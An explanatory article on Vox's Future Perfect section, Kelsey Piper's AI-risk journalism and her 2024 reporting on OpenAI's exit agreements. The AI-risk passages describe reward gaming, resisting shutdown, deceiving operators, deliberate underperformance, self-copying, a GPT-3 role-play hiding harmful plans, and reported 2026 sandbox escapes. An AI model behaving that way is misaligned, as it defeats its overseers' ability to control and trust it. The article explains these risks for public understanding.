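# Vox's Future Perfect and Kelsey Piper's coverage of AI risk, 2018–2025

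## What was Future Perfect, and who paid for it?

Future Perfect is a section of the American news website Vox. It opened on 15 October 2018 to cover the world's largest problems, including many that newspapers seldom treat as news. Its idea of which problems are largest came from effective altruism. Philanthropic grants have paid part of its costs. Kelsey Piper, one of its first writers, explained the dangers of advanced AI to a general audience years before ChatGPT's release. In May 2024 she revealed the exit agreements that kept former OpenAI employees from criticising the company.

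The journalists Ezra Klein, Melissa Bell and Matthew Yglesias started Vox with the company Vox Media in 2014. It specializes in explainers, articles that give the background to a story for readers new to it. Readers associate Vox with liberal politics in the United States, though it has no official ideology.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members compare charities by what a donation achieves, and many of them follow GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes a short list of the ones it considers best. The same kind of comparison led many of them to focus on farmed animals, which people slaughter by the billion every year, and on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Standard examples are engineered pandemics and AI risk, the danger that advanced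 AI systems cause a catastrophe, above all by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. The argument for putting such dangers first is that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing, so even a small cut in its probability could be worth a great deal to anyone who counts those generations.

### Origins and name

Dylan Matthews, who led the section, had worked with Klein at the Washington Post before Vox existed. In *Future Perfect*, a talk at a conference of effective altruists in October 2019, Piper traced the idea for the section to an argument the two men used to have at the Post while covering procedural minutiae in the Senate. Matthews would ask whether any of it was important, and Klein would answer that if they covered what really was, they would "never write about anything but malaria". Piper did not think that was quite true, but she described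 the section as an attempt to move further toward malaria than the rest of the daily news. In *One year of Future Perfect*, an anniversary newsletter, Matthews (2019) wrote that he and Klein had wanted to cover the most important subjects in the world, particularly those that other outlets did not already cover widely. Vox had other teams for politics, health and global warming.

By 2018 Matthews had already written for Vox about effective altruism, using gene editing to fight malaria, and his decision to give a kidney to a stranger. A Rockefeller Foundation grant for journalism that stepped back from the news cycle funded Future Perfect. According to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), Matthews and the policy editor Elbert Ventura ran the section at launch, Piper and Abby Higgins were the other writers, Byrd Pinkerton produced a weekly podcast,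 and Sammy Fries ran a twice-weekly newsletter. The first day's articles included an interview with Bill Gates and a piece on epidemics by the official who had coordinated the Obama administration's response to Ebola.

Nobody involved wanted effective altruism's name on the section. Piper said effective altruists worried that readers new to the movement would take the section for its official voice and blame the movement for the writers' mistakes. Vox wanted a journalistic project that was free to report against the movement if it had to. As an example, Piper said the section would send readers to GiveWell for as long as it was the best place to send them, but would report in detail if GiveWell turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts.

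The section was less separate from effective altruism than its name suggests. In the same talk, she called herself, Matthews and Klein effective altruists and said they did this work because it might do a lot of good. She also conceded that many people associated the section with the movement anyway.

### The editorial idea

Piper compared the section to sports and business desks, which assume their readers care about the subject and don't argue the point in every story. Future Perfect assumed its readers cared about the most important questions in the world, and tried to answer some of them and raise others. Piper distinguished the section from a trade paper for effective altruists and from a project that would choose each story by the good it was likely to do. She said the writers thought about those effects, but Vox's priority was good journalism.

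A large part of Future Perfect's work was on global health and development. It covered research on cash transfers to poor households, on how the transfers affect recipients' neighbours, and on microfinance, which Piper judged useful but less so than its early supporters had hoped. Matthews wrote about preventing suicides by pesticide, and Piper about the closure of No Lean Season, a development charity. Matthews doubted that most of these pieces would have appeared anywhere without Future Perfect.

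The clearest example of the method applied to animals is an article Piper wrote in the first months. She asked researchers how much evidence supported different kinds of animal advocacy. Several told her that campaigns aimed at companies were succeeding on a large scale, but that there was little evidence for efforts to persuade individuals to give up meat, especially leafleting. Her article explained this to readers who cared about animals and might not have known it. A newspaper would more usually have waited for an exposé of a particular farm, and the section covered those too.

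Future Perfect covered existential risk in long explainers, which laid out the general case for worrying about AI or biological dangers, and in shorter reports on advances in AI. It also published numbered forecasts for the year ahead. In *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Piper said she did not expect the forecasts to make her look especially good. She thought journalists who want readers to trust their predictions should let readers see how often they are right.

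Some important subjects rarely gave editors a timely reason to cover them. Animal welfare had few "newsy updates", as Matthews put it, because the slaughter continued steadily, and he regretted writing so little about it in the first year. The section partly solved this problem by covering plant-based meat. New burgers from Impossible Foods and Beyond Meat gave the writers product launches and a stock-market listing to report on, and a way to bring up factory farming. Matthews also wished he had learned more about domestic politics and the economy in China and India, because the future of poverty depends heavily on them.

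### Kelsey Piper in 2018

Piper came to Vox from outside journalism. She had founded and run the effective altruism group at Stanford University, graduated in 2016, and then headed the writing team at the recruiting company Triplebyte. She had also written a blog, The Unit of Caring, for years. She told Wiblin and Harris that she took the Vox job for effective altruist reasons, as one of the best ways she could find to improve the world.

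At Vox, Piper wrote mostly about factory farming, existential risks and ideas for repairing institutions, such as awarding scientific grants by lottery. On most days she pitched her editor about three stories, got one or two approved, called researchers, and tried to file a draft before going home, while also finishing edits on the previous day's piece. That is a fast pace for unfamiliar technical subjects, but it suited her because it kept her from holding drafts until they felt perfect. She said that she and Matthews lacked the expertise for science or climate reporting and relied on the Vox teams that had it.

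### The money

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $380,000 over 14 months. The grant paid for new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and it let Matthews leave the politics beat to work on Future Perfect full-time. Matt Herrick, a spokesman for the foundation, told Nieman Lab that lifting many people out of poverty would take big bets, that newly wealthy people and organisations were starting to make them, and that the section would explore their social effects. The podcast's second season covered philanthropy, including how donors shape the movements they fund, sometimes for the worse. According to Piper, Rockefeller otherwise gave the writers very little editorial direction.

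The Rockefeller Foundation did not renew its grant. Piper told an audience in October 2019 that the foundation had no major complaint, but that the grant went beyond what it normally funds. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online discussion board, lists the major donors after Rockefeller as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020–2021 and the BEMC Foundation in 2021–2023, but doesn't give the amounts. In 2022, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation also awarded Future Perfect a grant.

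Vox sold advertising beside its articles, and many of its departments had targets for page views. Future Perfect, which was supported by grants, had no such targets. Advertisements on its pages earned money for Vox's main business, but the section did not depend on that money to survive. Piper said that Vox had planned to keep the writers even without grants, but would probably have moved them toward the subjects that drew readers, which were AI and plant-based meat.

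That answer shows that donor funding mattered most for articles on global health and development. They rarely reached beyond a loyal core of readers, so they had the most to lose from a page-view target. Articles on AI did fairly well, and Piper's explainers might have survived on their own traffic. The funding didn't entirely remove the pressure to attract readers. Writers still want people to read their work, as she admitted, and page views remained "pretty important".

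In the same session, Piper said the section would probably turn down money from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's community, and direct grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with the movement. She said such a grant would interfere with readers' confidence, and possibly the writers' own, that the writers could say whatever they thought. The problem was acute with Open Philanthropy because it funded so much of the work on AI safety and farmed animals that Future Perfect reported on. A writer assessing one of those projects would have had the same funder as the people running it.

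Piper was describing a fairly narrow inclination, and she had just told an audience of effective altruists that the section would take their money in order to grow. Animal Charity Evaluators, which became a donor the following year, belongs to the same movement and recommends animal charities much as GiveWell recommends charities that help people. Its staff had been among Piper's sources for the article on leafleting and corporate campaigns. So the section did accept money from an effective altruist organisation in a field it covered, though that organisation was far smaller than Open Philanthropy and had a stake in fewer of the section's subjects.

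### Staff and departures

Future Perfect started with three writers and for a while had two. In February 2019 Piper and Matthews were writing it, and Sigal Samuel was about to join from The Atlantic. That October, Piper told the conference that three writers could not cover every story within the section's scope, and that a larger staff could take on stranger subjects and reporting that needed time or travel.

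By August 2022 the team had grown to nine, according to the EA Forum: Piper, Matthews, Samuel, Bryan Walsh, Izzie Ramirez, Kenny Torrella, Muizz Akhtar, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg and Siobhan McDonough. The section had started Pandemic-Proof that April, a series on how governments and others could prepare for future pandemics.

Future Perfect's two best-known writers on effective altruism both left in 2025. Piper became a staff writer at The Argument, a magazine launched on 18 August to make the case for liberalism against the populist right. Its founder, Jerusalem Demsas, had worked at Vox before moving to The Atlantic, and Yglesias was among the contributors. *The left gets a new publication* (Tani, 2025) reported that the company had raised around $4 million, more than ten times the grant that started Future Perfect, at a valuation of $20 million. The investors included Arnold Ventures,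 the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and Open Philanthropy, and the economist Tyler Cowen's Emergent Ventures added a grant. In 2019 Piper had said she thought Future Perfect would refuse direct funding from Open Philanthropy, which was now helping to finance her new employer. One investor among several has less influence over a company than a sole donor has over a small section, but the worry about what readers will think applies to both.

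Her last position at Vox is not quite certain. Tani calls her a former contributing editor of Future Perfect, while The Argument's *The Team* describes her as a former staff writer there. Both descriptions fit if she left the staff job first and kept a looser connection for a time. Exactly when she left is unclear.

Roush (2025), in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*, reported on 28 October that Matthews was joining the funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that year. He started in December as an associate program officer, a grantmaking role, in its fund for abundance and growth.

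Future Perfect outlasted them, under a new owner. On 8 July 2026 James Murdoch's holding company, Lupa Systems (2026), announced that it had completed its purchase of Vox, New York Magazine and the Vox Media Podcast Network. Six weeks later Vox laid off four employees and narrowed its coverage to five areas: changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. A source told Katz (2026), in *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition*, that the cuts were unrelated to the sale. Neither AI nor global poverty is listed by name, though articles on either could fit under several of the five areas.

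Walsh left that same month, also for Coefficient Giving. *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving* (Roush, 2026) still described Future Perfect in the present tense as a section about the policies, people and forces that could make the future better for everyone. The description does not mention effective altruism.

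## What did Piper tell readers about AI risk, and what influence did it have?

Piper first tried to persuade readers that AI risk was a serious subject. On 2 November 2018, less than three weeks after Future Perfect opened, Vox ran her article *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*, and told readers in a line above it that the danger was not "just a weird worry" of Musk's. She made her full case on 21 December in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, a long explainer that answered nine questions.

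### The argument of the 2018 explainer

Piper began by distinguishing narrow AI, which could beat people at a well-defined task such as chess, from general AI, which would surpass them at many tasks and which nobody had yet built. Narrow systems had recently improved at translation, Go, generating images and predicting how proteins fold, and they were becoming less narrow. Programmers used to write separate rules for each problem, such as edge detectors for computer vision or heuristics for chess, but newer systems learned from data, and the same approach worked for vision, language and games. Piper also wrote that nobody knew how to build a system that could find a particular desk in an unfamiliar building, or one that could read a book and retain its concepts.

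She did not think those limits showed that general AI was far off. For most of the field's history, researchers had lacked the computing power to test their ideas properly, and many methods that had seemed useless worked once more computing power was available. The price of computing was falling about tenfold each decade. Experts had also been badly wrong about new technology before. Piper quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. And a system that was poor at everything except building AI could design a better AI engineer, which could then design a better one still, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

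The explainer's central claim is that an AI system learns to score well on whatever measure its designers choose, and that this measure is seldom exactly what they want. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI company DeepMind, had compiled a list of cases where this went wrong. In one of Piper's examples, researchers wanted simulated creatures to jump, so they measured how far the creatures' feet rose above the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. A system playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge raised its score with a bug that made a key reappear. Another system gained almost a million points through a glitch that its researchers couldn't explain.

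These failures did little harm because the systems had limited abilities. To explain why greater ability would change that, Piper cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources, become more efficient and resist shutdown. A chess program, for example, would be more likely to win if it evaluated moves better, used more computers and stopped anyone who tried to turn it off during a game. Nobody has to program these aims in, and they involve no hostility. In Piper's most extreme example, a system whose goal is to estimate a number with high confidence kills everyone with a biological weapon to free the world's computers for its calculation.

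A capable system would also be hard to stop. It could give whatever answers kept its operators calm, or perform below its real ability until they gave it more computing power and data. With internet access, it could copy itself to other machines. Piper thought connecting AI systems to the internet was probably a terrible idea, but she expected companies to do it anyway because the data was useful and the systems had to make money. If many companies and governments built such systems, everyone's safety would depend on the least cautious of them. She also didn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem, because a system could understand what people value and still pursue something else.

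The hardest step in this argument is from games to human extinction. The poles and glitches show systems exploiting a bad measure inside a simulation, but not making plans about the people outside it. Omohundro's argument supports this step only for systems that pursue goals persistently in the wider world. Piper took for granted that powerful AI would do so, an assumption she returned to seven years later.

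She also reported that researchers disagreed about the danger. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had written that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat, and Russell and Allan Dafoe of Oxford had published a reply. Some sceptics thought general AI was too distant to plan for, while others feared that exaggerated promises would ruin the field's reputation. Those who accepted the danger still disagreed about when general AI would arrive, how badly things could go and which safety work would help. Piper thought the two camps were closer than they seemed, since even Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic, supported work on precautions. But researchers could support that work and still think the danger unlikely.

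Piper made a modest recommendation, which was to do much more research. She compared advanced AI to a rocket that people must get right before launch. By one estimate, about 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety, and governments had done very little planning.

### Two versions of the opening

The explainer's opening exists in two versions, and both attribute the concern to prominent figures at Oxford and Berkeley and to many AI researchers. In a copy that the blog TheWAY made on 27 December 2018, they fear that carelessly deployed AI "could end all life on earth". In later versions, they fear that AI "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future".

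The warning about all life on earth was in the earlier version, since the blog included it within six days of publication. Vox also made a smaller change to the introduction, from "catastrophic threat" to "catastrophic danger", and ArtsJournal's *Should You Be Afraid Of AI?* quoted the newer phrase on 9 May 2019. If Vox made both changes together, the new opening was live by then. It is unclear whether Vox ever explained the change to readers.

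Human extinction would not end all life on earth, and Piper's argument was about what happens to people. The later wording fits existential risk, a broader idea than extinction. It describes the concern better but is vaguer to a reader who has never heard of it.

### From more research to a ban

By 2022 Piper could show readers the technology itself. She had GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, write most of the first paragraph of *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (2022). The article mainly added an explanation of scale to her earlier case. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, had told her in 2019 that the method behind these systems was "scalable", meaning that they kept improving as developers added data and computing power. GPT-3 could generally do what its predecessor GPT-2 could not, and most of the difference was size. But engineers often did not know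 why a small change improved a model's performance, and larger models were harder to interpret.

Piper also asked GPT-3 to play an AI bent on taking over humanity and to put its "real thoughts" in brackets. She then offered it a job helping children who struggled to read. It replied with a polite acceptance and, in brackets, a plan to collect the pupils' data and use it to learn how to control people. Piper thought the exchange showed that even a fairly simple model could produce reassuring statements alongside quite different reasoning about harm. She told readers that GPT-3 was not plotting anything, because it was playing the part she had given it.

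That possibility matters to an argument she took from Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Developers reward a model for behaviour that looks good to them, so training may teach it to look safe while it disregards what they want. In the game examples, a designer who notices a creature growing into a pole can choose a better measure. This problem is harder because the measure is the developers' own judgement.

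The article's use of survey evidence was weaker. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that summer, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that AI's effects would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Piper wrote that nearly half of "the smartest people working on AI" believed their work might contribute to humanity's annihilation. This overstated the result, because extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome and the survey did not identify the smartest people in the field. The median respondent thought AI was more likely to be good than bad.

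Her demands had grown since 2018. She now objected that the industry was largely regulating itself. She thought the most helpful regulation might be to slow the development of extremely powerful systems, though technology companies would hate it.

In 2024 Piper reported on OpenAI's exit agreements. The following year, at The Argument, she reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. She wrote in the review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, that she agreed with about half of what they said.

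Piper accepted that an AI far more capable than people, with long-term goals and no particular wish to protect them, could destroy humanity. Plans to contain it reminded her of a five-year-old's plan to trap a parent in a room and eat ice cream, made by a child who knows too little to see why it will fail. She added that even a perfect plan would need people to follow it, and they were already running AI output on their own computers without supervision. A reader commented at The Argument that humans are far more intelligent than the mosquitoes that carry malaria but still haven't got rid of them. This is a good objection to any general rule that the more intelligent side wins, but it is weaker evidence that people could control a system with its own goals and abilities.

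The rest of the book did not convince her, and she remained uncertain whether developers could shape an AI's aims well enough to keep people safe. She also thought the book barely defended two assumptions it needed: that nobody could soon build a superintelligent system that answered questions honestly but had no long-term goals, and that it made no sense to wait for more warning signs. She thought most of the intelligent disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares was about the first assumption, which her own explainer had made without comment in 2018.

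Piper guessed that the leading companies would build systems that were superintelligent in some respects but far from generally so. One reader asked why she wrote about anything else if AI might soon kill everyone. Piper answered that she was "very skeptical" about the "soon" and expected GPT-6 to be a notable improvement but still well short of superintelligence. She also thought dealing with AI would require a working political system, which was a reason to write about politics.

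Between 2018 and 2025, Piper's account of the danger changed much less than her view of what to do about it. The policy she now proposed was far stricter than anything in the earlier articles. She wanted the government to forbid companies to build superintelligence, and she wanted it to seek other countries' cooperation. She objected to the companies' attempts whether or not they were likely to succeed soon, writing, "These are not their risks to take." But she doubted that the world would agree to the global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted unless there was proof that superintelligence was possible, close and uncontrollable.

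### The 2018 claims in 2026

Some of the explainer's claims had held up well by September 2026. Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Anthropic's models had broken out of their sandboxes, closed environments for testing software, and compromised at least three organisations. Anthropic hired the research organisation METR to investigate. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless". He described the attack as one of several incidents of AI models "going rogue".

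These cases support Piper's warning that capable systems may act in ways their makers did not intend, and that containment can fail. They are weaker evidence for Omohundro's argument that systems will seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals. To test his argument, investigators would have to establish why the models acted as they did.

Piper was also right that companies would connect AI to the internet despite the danger. Her 2025 review mentions AI agents that ran Twitter accounts and vending machines. But her list of things AI couldn't do was soon out of date. Four years after writing that nobody could design a system to read a book and retain its concepts, she told readers that language models wrote essays as well as a typical undergraduate.

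Recursive self-improvement, once a thought experiment, has become a stated concern inside the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned about its risks in September 2026, which makes Piper's guess a year earlier that superintelligence was a long way off seem less likely to be right. In 2018 she quoted a paper that found almost no public policy on general AI, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

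The catastrophe has not happened. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions and evading oversight. This is only slight evidence against Piper's explainer, because she was warning about systems more capable than those of 2018 and gave no date for them.

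### Readers, donors and students

It is hard to say how many people learned any of this from Future Perfect. In her October 2019 talk, Piper estimated that about 10,000 people read almost everything the section published. Her article on the backlash against plant-based meat had recently reached 2.5 million viewers in a few days. She said articles on AI did "pretty well" but gave no figure.

The 10,000 steady readers were a small audience for a national news site. Effective altruists made up a large part of the section's readership, so many of these readers had probably already seen the argument about AI. The 2.5 million viewers show that the section could reach far beyond the movement, but they came for a story about food. Page views also don't show that anyone finished the article or changed their mind.

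Donations are better evidence that Vox's coverage affected what people did. GiveWell asks its donors what prompted them to give, and those who named Vox gave about $250,000 in 2018. The true total was probably higher, since many donors leave the question blank or give directly to the charities. Future Perfect existed for only the last eleven weeks of that year, but most donations arrive in November and December, so Piper credited the section with some but not all of the money. The money went to the charities GiveWell recommends, so it isn't evidence of donors' opinions on AI.

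Piper said Barack Obama had recommended some of the section's articles, and senators often shared pieces about their own policies. That access to politicians was useful because AI risk may need legislation, though the senators did not necessarily learn anything from the articles they shared.

The explainer's use in teaching is the most direct evidence of influence on AI. In November 2020 the EA Handbook (2020), a collection of readings on the EA Forum, placed it straight after the introduction to its chapter on AI risk. People were still trying to read it there in July 2025, when two complained that Vox required a subscription and other users posted a link to an archived copy. The explainer also had a little reach outside effective altruism. Giving Compass, a site that advises donors, recommended it and asked how donors could help fund the work, and the business newsletter EnterpriseAM summarised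 its arguments. The handbook's readers had already sought out effective altruism, so its use there shows that the explainer helped to educate newcomers, not that it changed general opinion.

None of this evidence isolates the section's effect on public opinion about AI. That would require comparing readers with similar people who had not read the section, or testing people's views before and after reading it. Piper did not claim to know its effect. She hoped that in five years some people would be attending effective altruism conferences because of Future Perfect, and she was sure that at least some of her hopes for its influence would not be realized.

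### Publicity and its dangers

Piper also worried that publicity could do harm. In biosecurity, an article might draw attention to a powerful way of hurting people. With AI, she worried that readers would absorb a simple story, in which technology companies are about to do something stupid and the government should regulate them first. She thought the more accurate story, which is harder to tell, was that any developer, whether a company, a government or a nonprofit, will run into very hard technical problems. The results, in her view, will probably be bad even under rules that look conservative. If the public later needed to understand this harder story, journalists who had spread the simple one might already have used up public approval on the wrong measures. She asked effective altruists to email her when an article seemed likely to do more harm than good.

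A resignation brought AI risk to a much wider public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post drew 159 million views, according to Newton. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. His reply drew 41 million views.

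A writer for Fortune (2026) noticed that the news had reached her group chat with other reporters, none of whom covered technology. She thought Coxon's confidence and Hubinger's quick agreement had made the danger seem more serious, and that worries about data centres and jobs had made the public more willing to listen. Newton also pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Hubinger had been giving similar warnings since at least 2022, when far fewer people noticed. Piper and others had made the argument for years before insiders at a famous company repeated it when the public was uneasy. Piper's work may have prepared some reporters and politicians to take those insiders seriously, but we can't tell from the viewing figures.

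Coxon's charge that neither company was "acting responsibly" is close to the simple story Piper had worried about. Hubinger told a harder story in his reply, saying that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but that it still had no plan for making a superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intended.

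## How did the OpenAI nondisparagement story come out, and what did it change?

In May 2024 two resignations drew attention to how little former OpenAI employees said about the company. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, announced his departure on 14 May, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with him, resigned at almost the same time. The team studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever had also joined the board's attempt to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November. The board had said only that Altman was not "consistently candid" with it.

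In a friendly departure message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote only "I resigned". Several other safety researchers had left in the preceding months without much explanation. William Saunders, who had left the same team in February, answered "no comment" when asked why he quit.

Leike gave his reasons on Friday 17 May, saying that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The same day, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) explained why so few others had spoken. Piper had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff, which barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity worth millions of dollars.

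### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, was the only former employee the story named as having refused to sign the exit agreement. He had written publicly that he left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built general AI. He refused to sign because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, though he said at the time that he wasn't sure what he would want to say.

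He thought the refusal had cost him equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. He later told a reader that this total included the equity, which meant his family had about 15% left. He was still bound by the ordinary confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he could give his opinion of the company but could not reveal its secrets.

Other people also helped Piper, and she saw papers OpenAI had sent to several of them. But those who had signed the agreement would have broken it by confirming it existed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, so he could confirm under his own name what refusing had meant for him. A person close to the company told Piper they knew of nobody who had refused before him.

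OpenAI later told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed. If that is true, Kokotajlo never lost his, but he had no such assurance when he decided not to sign.

### How the agreements worked

A nondisparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company. Employers often buy that promise with severance money that the employee would not otherwise receive, but OpenAI used pay that its employees had already earned.

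Much of that pay came as profit participation units, a form of equity that gave employees a share in the company's value. Many employees' units were worth more than their salaries. The units vested over time, and people in the technology industry understand vested equity to belong to the employee, so the company can't take it back.

Under the papers employees signed on joining, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release", and OpenAI could cancel the vested units of anyone who didn't. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. Piper said none of the employees she spoke to had given the requirement much thought.

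Besides a promise not to sue, the release that OpenAI sent departing employees included a lifelong ban on criticism, a secrecy clause covering the release itself, and terms on arbitration and on recruiting former colleagues. The company also pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was doing things "by the book".

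After one man declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units. Instead, it sent him new papers under which he would not be eligible for future sales unless he signed. OpenAI is a private company, so its employees can't sell their units on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises. The company decided who could take part, so he would be unable to sell his units if it excluded him.

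Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI on 1 March with $2 million in vested units and $150,000 in savings. The papers she signed when she joined give her until 30 April to sign a general release, but the release she receives on her last day has a deadline of 8 March. If she signs, she gets no new money, keeps the $2 million on paper, and can never criticise the company or tell anyone why. If she refuses, OpenAI can cancel the units, leaving her with $150,000. If she finds a lawyer and holds out, OpenAI may let her keep the units but exclude her from its sales, so she can't spend the $2 million.

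### Could OpenAI have enforced them?

There was a good argument that it could not. Contract law generally requires each side to receive something in exchange for a new promise, and letting the engineer keep units she already owned gave her nothing new. She had also agreed to sign a general release, but such a release doesn't normally include a lifelong ban on criticism. On this view, she could have met her obligation by having her own lawyer write an ordinary release.

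The argument had gaps. The employment papers might have defined "general release" more broadly than usual, and OpenAI could have added a small benefit, such as a promise not to criticise the employee, to make the exchange valid. State law could also have changed the answer. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", but that criticism doesn't settle how a court would have ruled.

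Labour law offered another way to challenge OpenAI's agreements. According to IT Brew (2024), the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise, had severely restricted nondisparagement terms in severance agreements in 2023. But its decision did not cover supervisors, and it concerned workers' collective rights, so it might not have protected a researcher who wanted to criticise OpenAI's safety testing.

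The agreements could silence people even if a court would have thrown them out. If the engineer's lawyer gives her an 80% chance of winning, she still has a 20% chance of losing $2 million, an expected loss of $400,000 before legal fees. In return, she would be free to make criticisms that mostly benefit other people. Even if she won, OpenAI might find a reason to exclude her from its sales.

The secrecy clause made this worse. Former employees couldn't openly compare their agreements or publicly raise money for a test case, and employees about to leave couldn't learn from those who had already left. Many of the people Piper spoke to were also afraid of Altman. Seven days was very little time to find a lawyer and weigh all this.

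### The apology of 18 May

OpenAI did not answer Piper's questions before the 17 May story appeared. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. She asked the spokesperson whether it was, and the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

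Altman apologised on X the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and wrote, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." He said OpenAI had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and told former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

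OpenAI had never carried out the threat, but this is weak evidence that the threat did no harm, because if almost everyone signed, the company had almost no occasion to carry it out. OpenAI apparently did not impose the same terms on everyone. Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy there, said he was under no nondisparagement obligation, and Piper later noted that OpenAI had not offered such an agreement to another former employee, Geoffrey Irving.

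### What the signatures show

Piper's second story, on 22 May, was about what OpenAI's leaders had known. She had obtained hundreds of pages of company documents, and Vox published the most important ones so that readers could check the wording and signatures.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, who had been vice president of people, had both signed a separation letter that required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The wording made the threat clear, so the signatures are good evidence that Kwon and Yoon had the chance to know about it, but they don't prove that either of them read a standard letter carefully. The letter also mentions only a release of claims, so it doesn't show that they knew about the lifelong ban on criticism.

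Kwon had already told staff, in a message leaked to Vox, that the provision had been in place since 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was "on me".

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the nondisparagement agreement itself, which gave the employee nothing in return except equity that had already vested. His signature is the most direct evidence that a senior executive approved the whole exchange, though it doesn't show whether he discussed it with Altman. One document he signed dates from 29 April 2024, so OpenAI was still using these terms around the time Kwon says the team noticed the problem.

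Altman signed the incorporation documents of the company that holds employees' equity, dated 10 April 2023. They contain the 60-day condition, and they allow OpenAI to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismisses and to decide who may sell. Piper read them because OpenAI had told the former employee with the lawyer that its authority came from them. She scrolled to the last page to see who had set up these terms. She found three signatures, all Altman's, and messaged her boss on a Sunday night to ask if she could call.

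Altman had therefore formally approved the power to cancel vested equity 13 months before he apologised for it. Either he knew about the clauses or he signed an important document without taking them in. His signature does not show that he knew what the "general release" contained, or that he knew company representatives were using the clauses to pressure people who left.

Altman's apology is vague enough to be consistent with some of the evidence, because by "this" he could have meant the clauses or the way the company used them. The documents make it hard to believe that nobody had ever shown him the clauses, but he may not have known about the seven-day deadlines and the emails. Gizmodo reported that the documents "suggest Altman did know", which is fair only if it refers to the clauses.

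Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon did not explain, but said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem. OpenAI did not respond when Piper asked whether Altman's signature contradicted his public statement.

### What OpenAI changed

The release of former employees is the clearest result of the two stories. Altman's first offer, on 18 May, required each person to contact him, which was a lot to ask of people who feared him. OpenAI went much further in a statement that Vox added to the second story on the evening it appeared. It said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the clauses they had signed, except where those clauses were mutual.

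OpenAI wrote to former employees the next day that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that employees had been raising concerns since Vox's report. OpenAI says it was already rewriting the exit papers, so people who left later might have had better terms anyway. But there is no sign that it had planned to release those who had already signed.

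The exception covered agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Piper later wrote that Sutskever had one and that some of the former OpenAI staff who led Anthropic probably did too. The release therefore excluded some of the people who knew most about the company.

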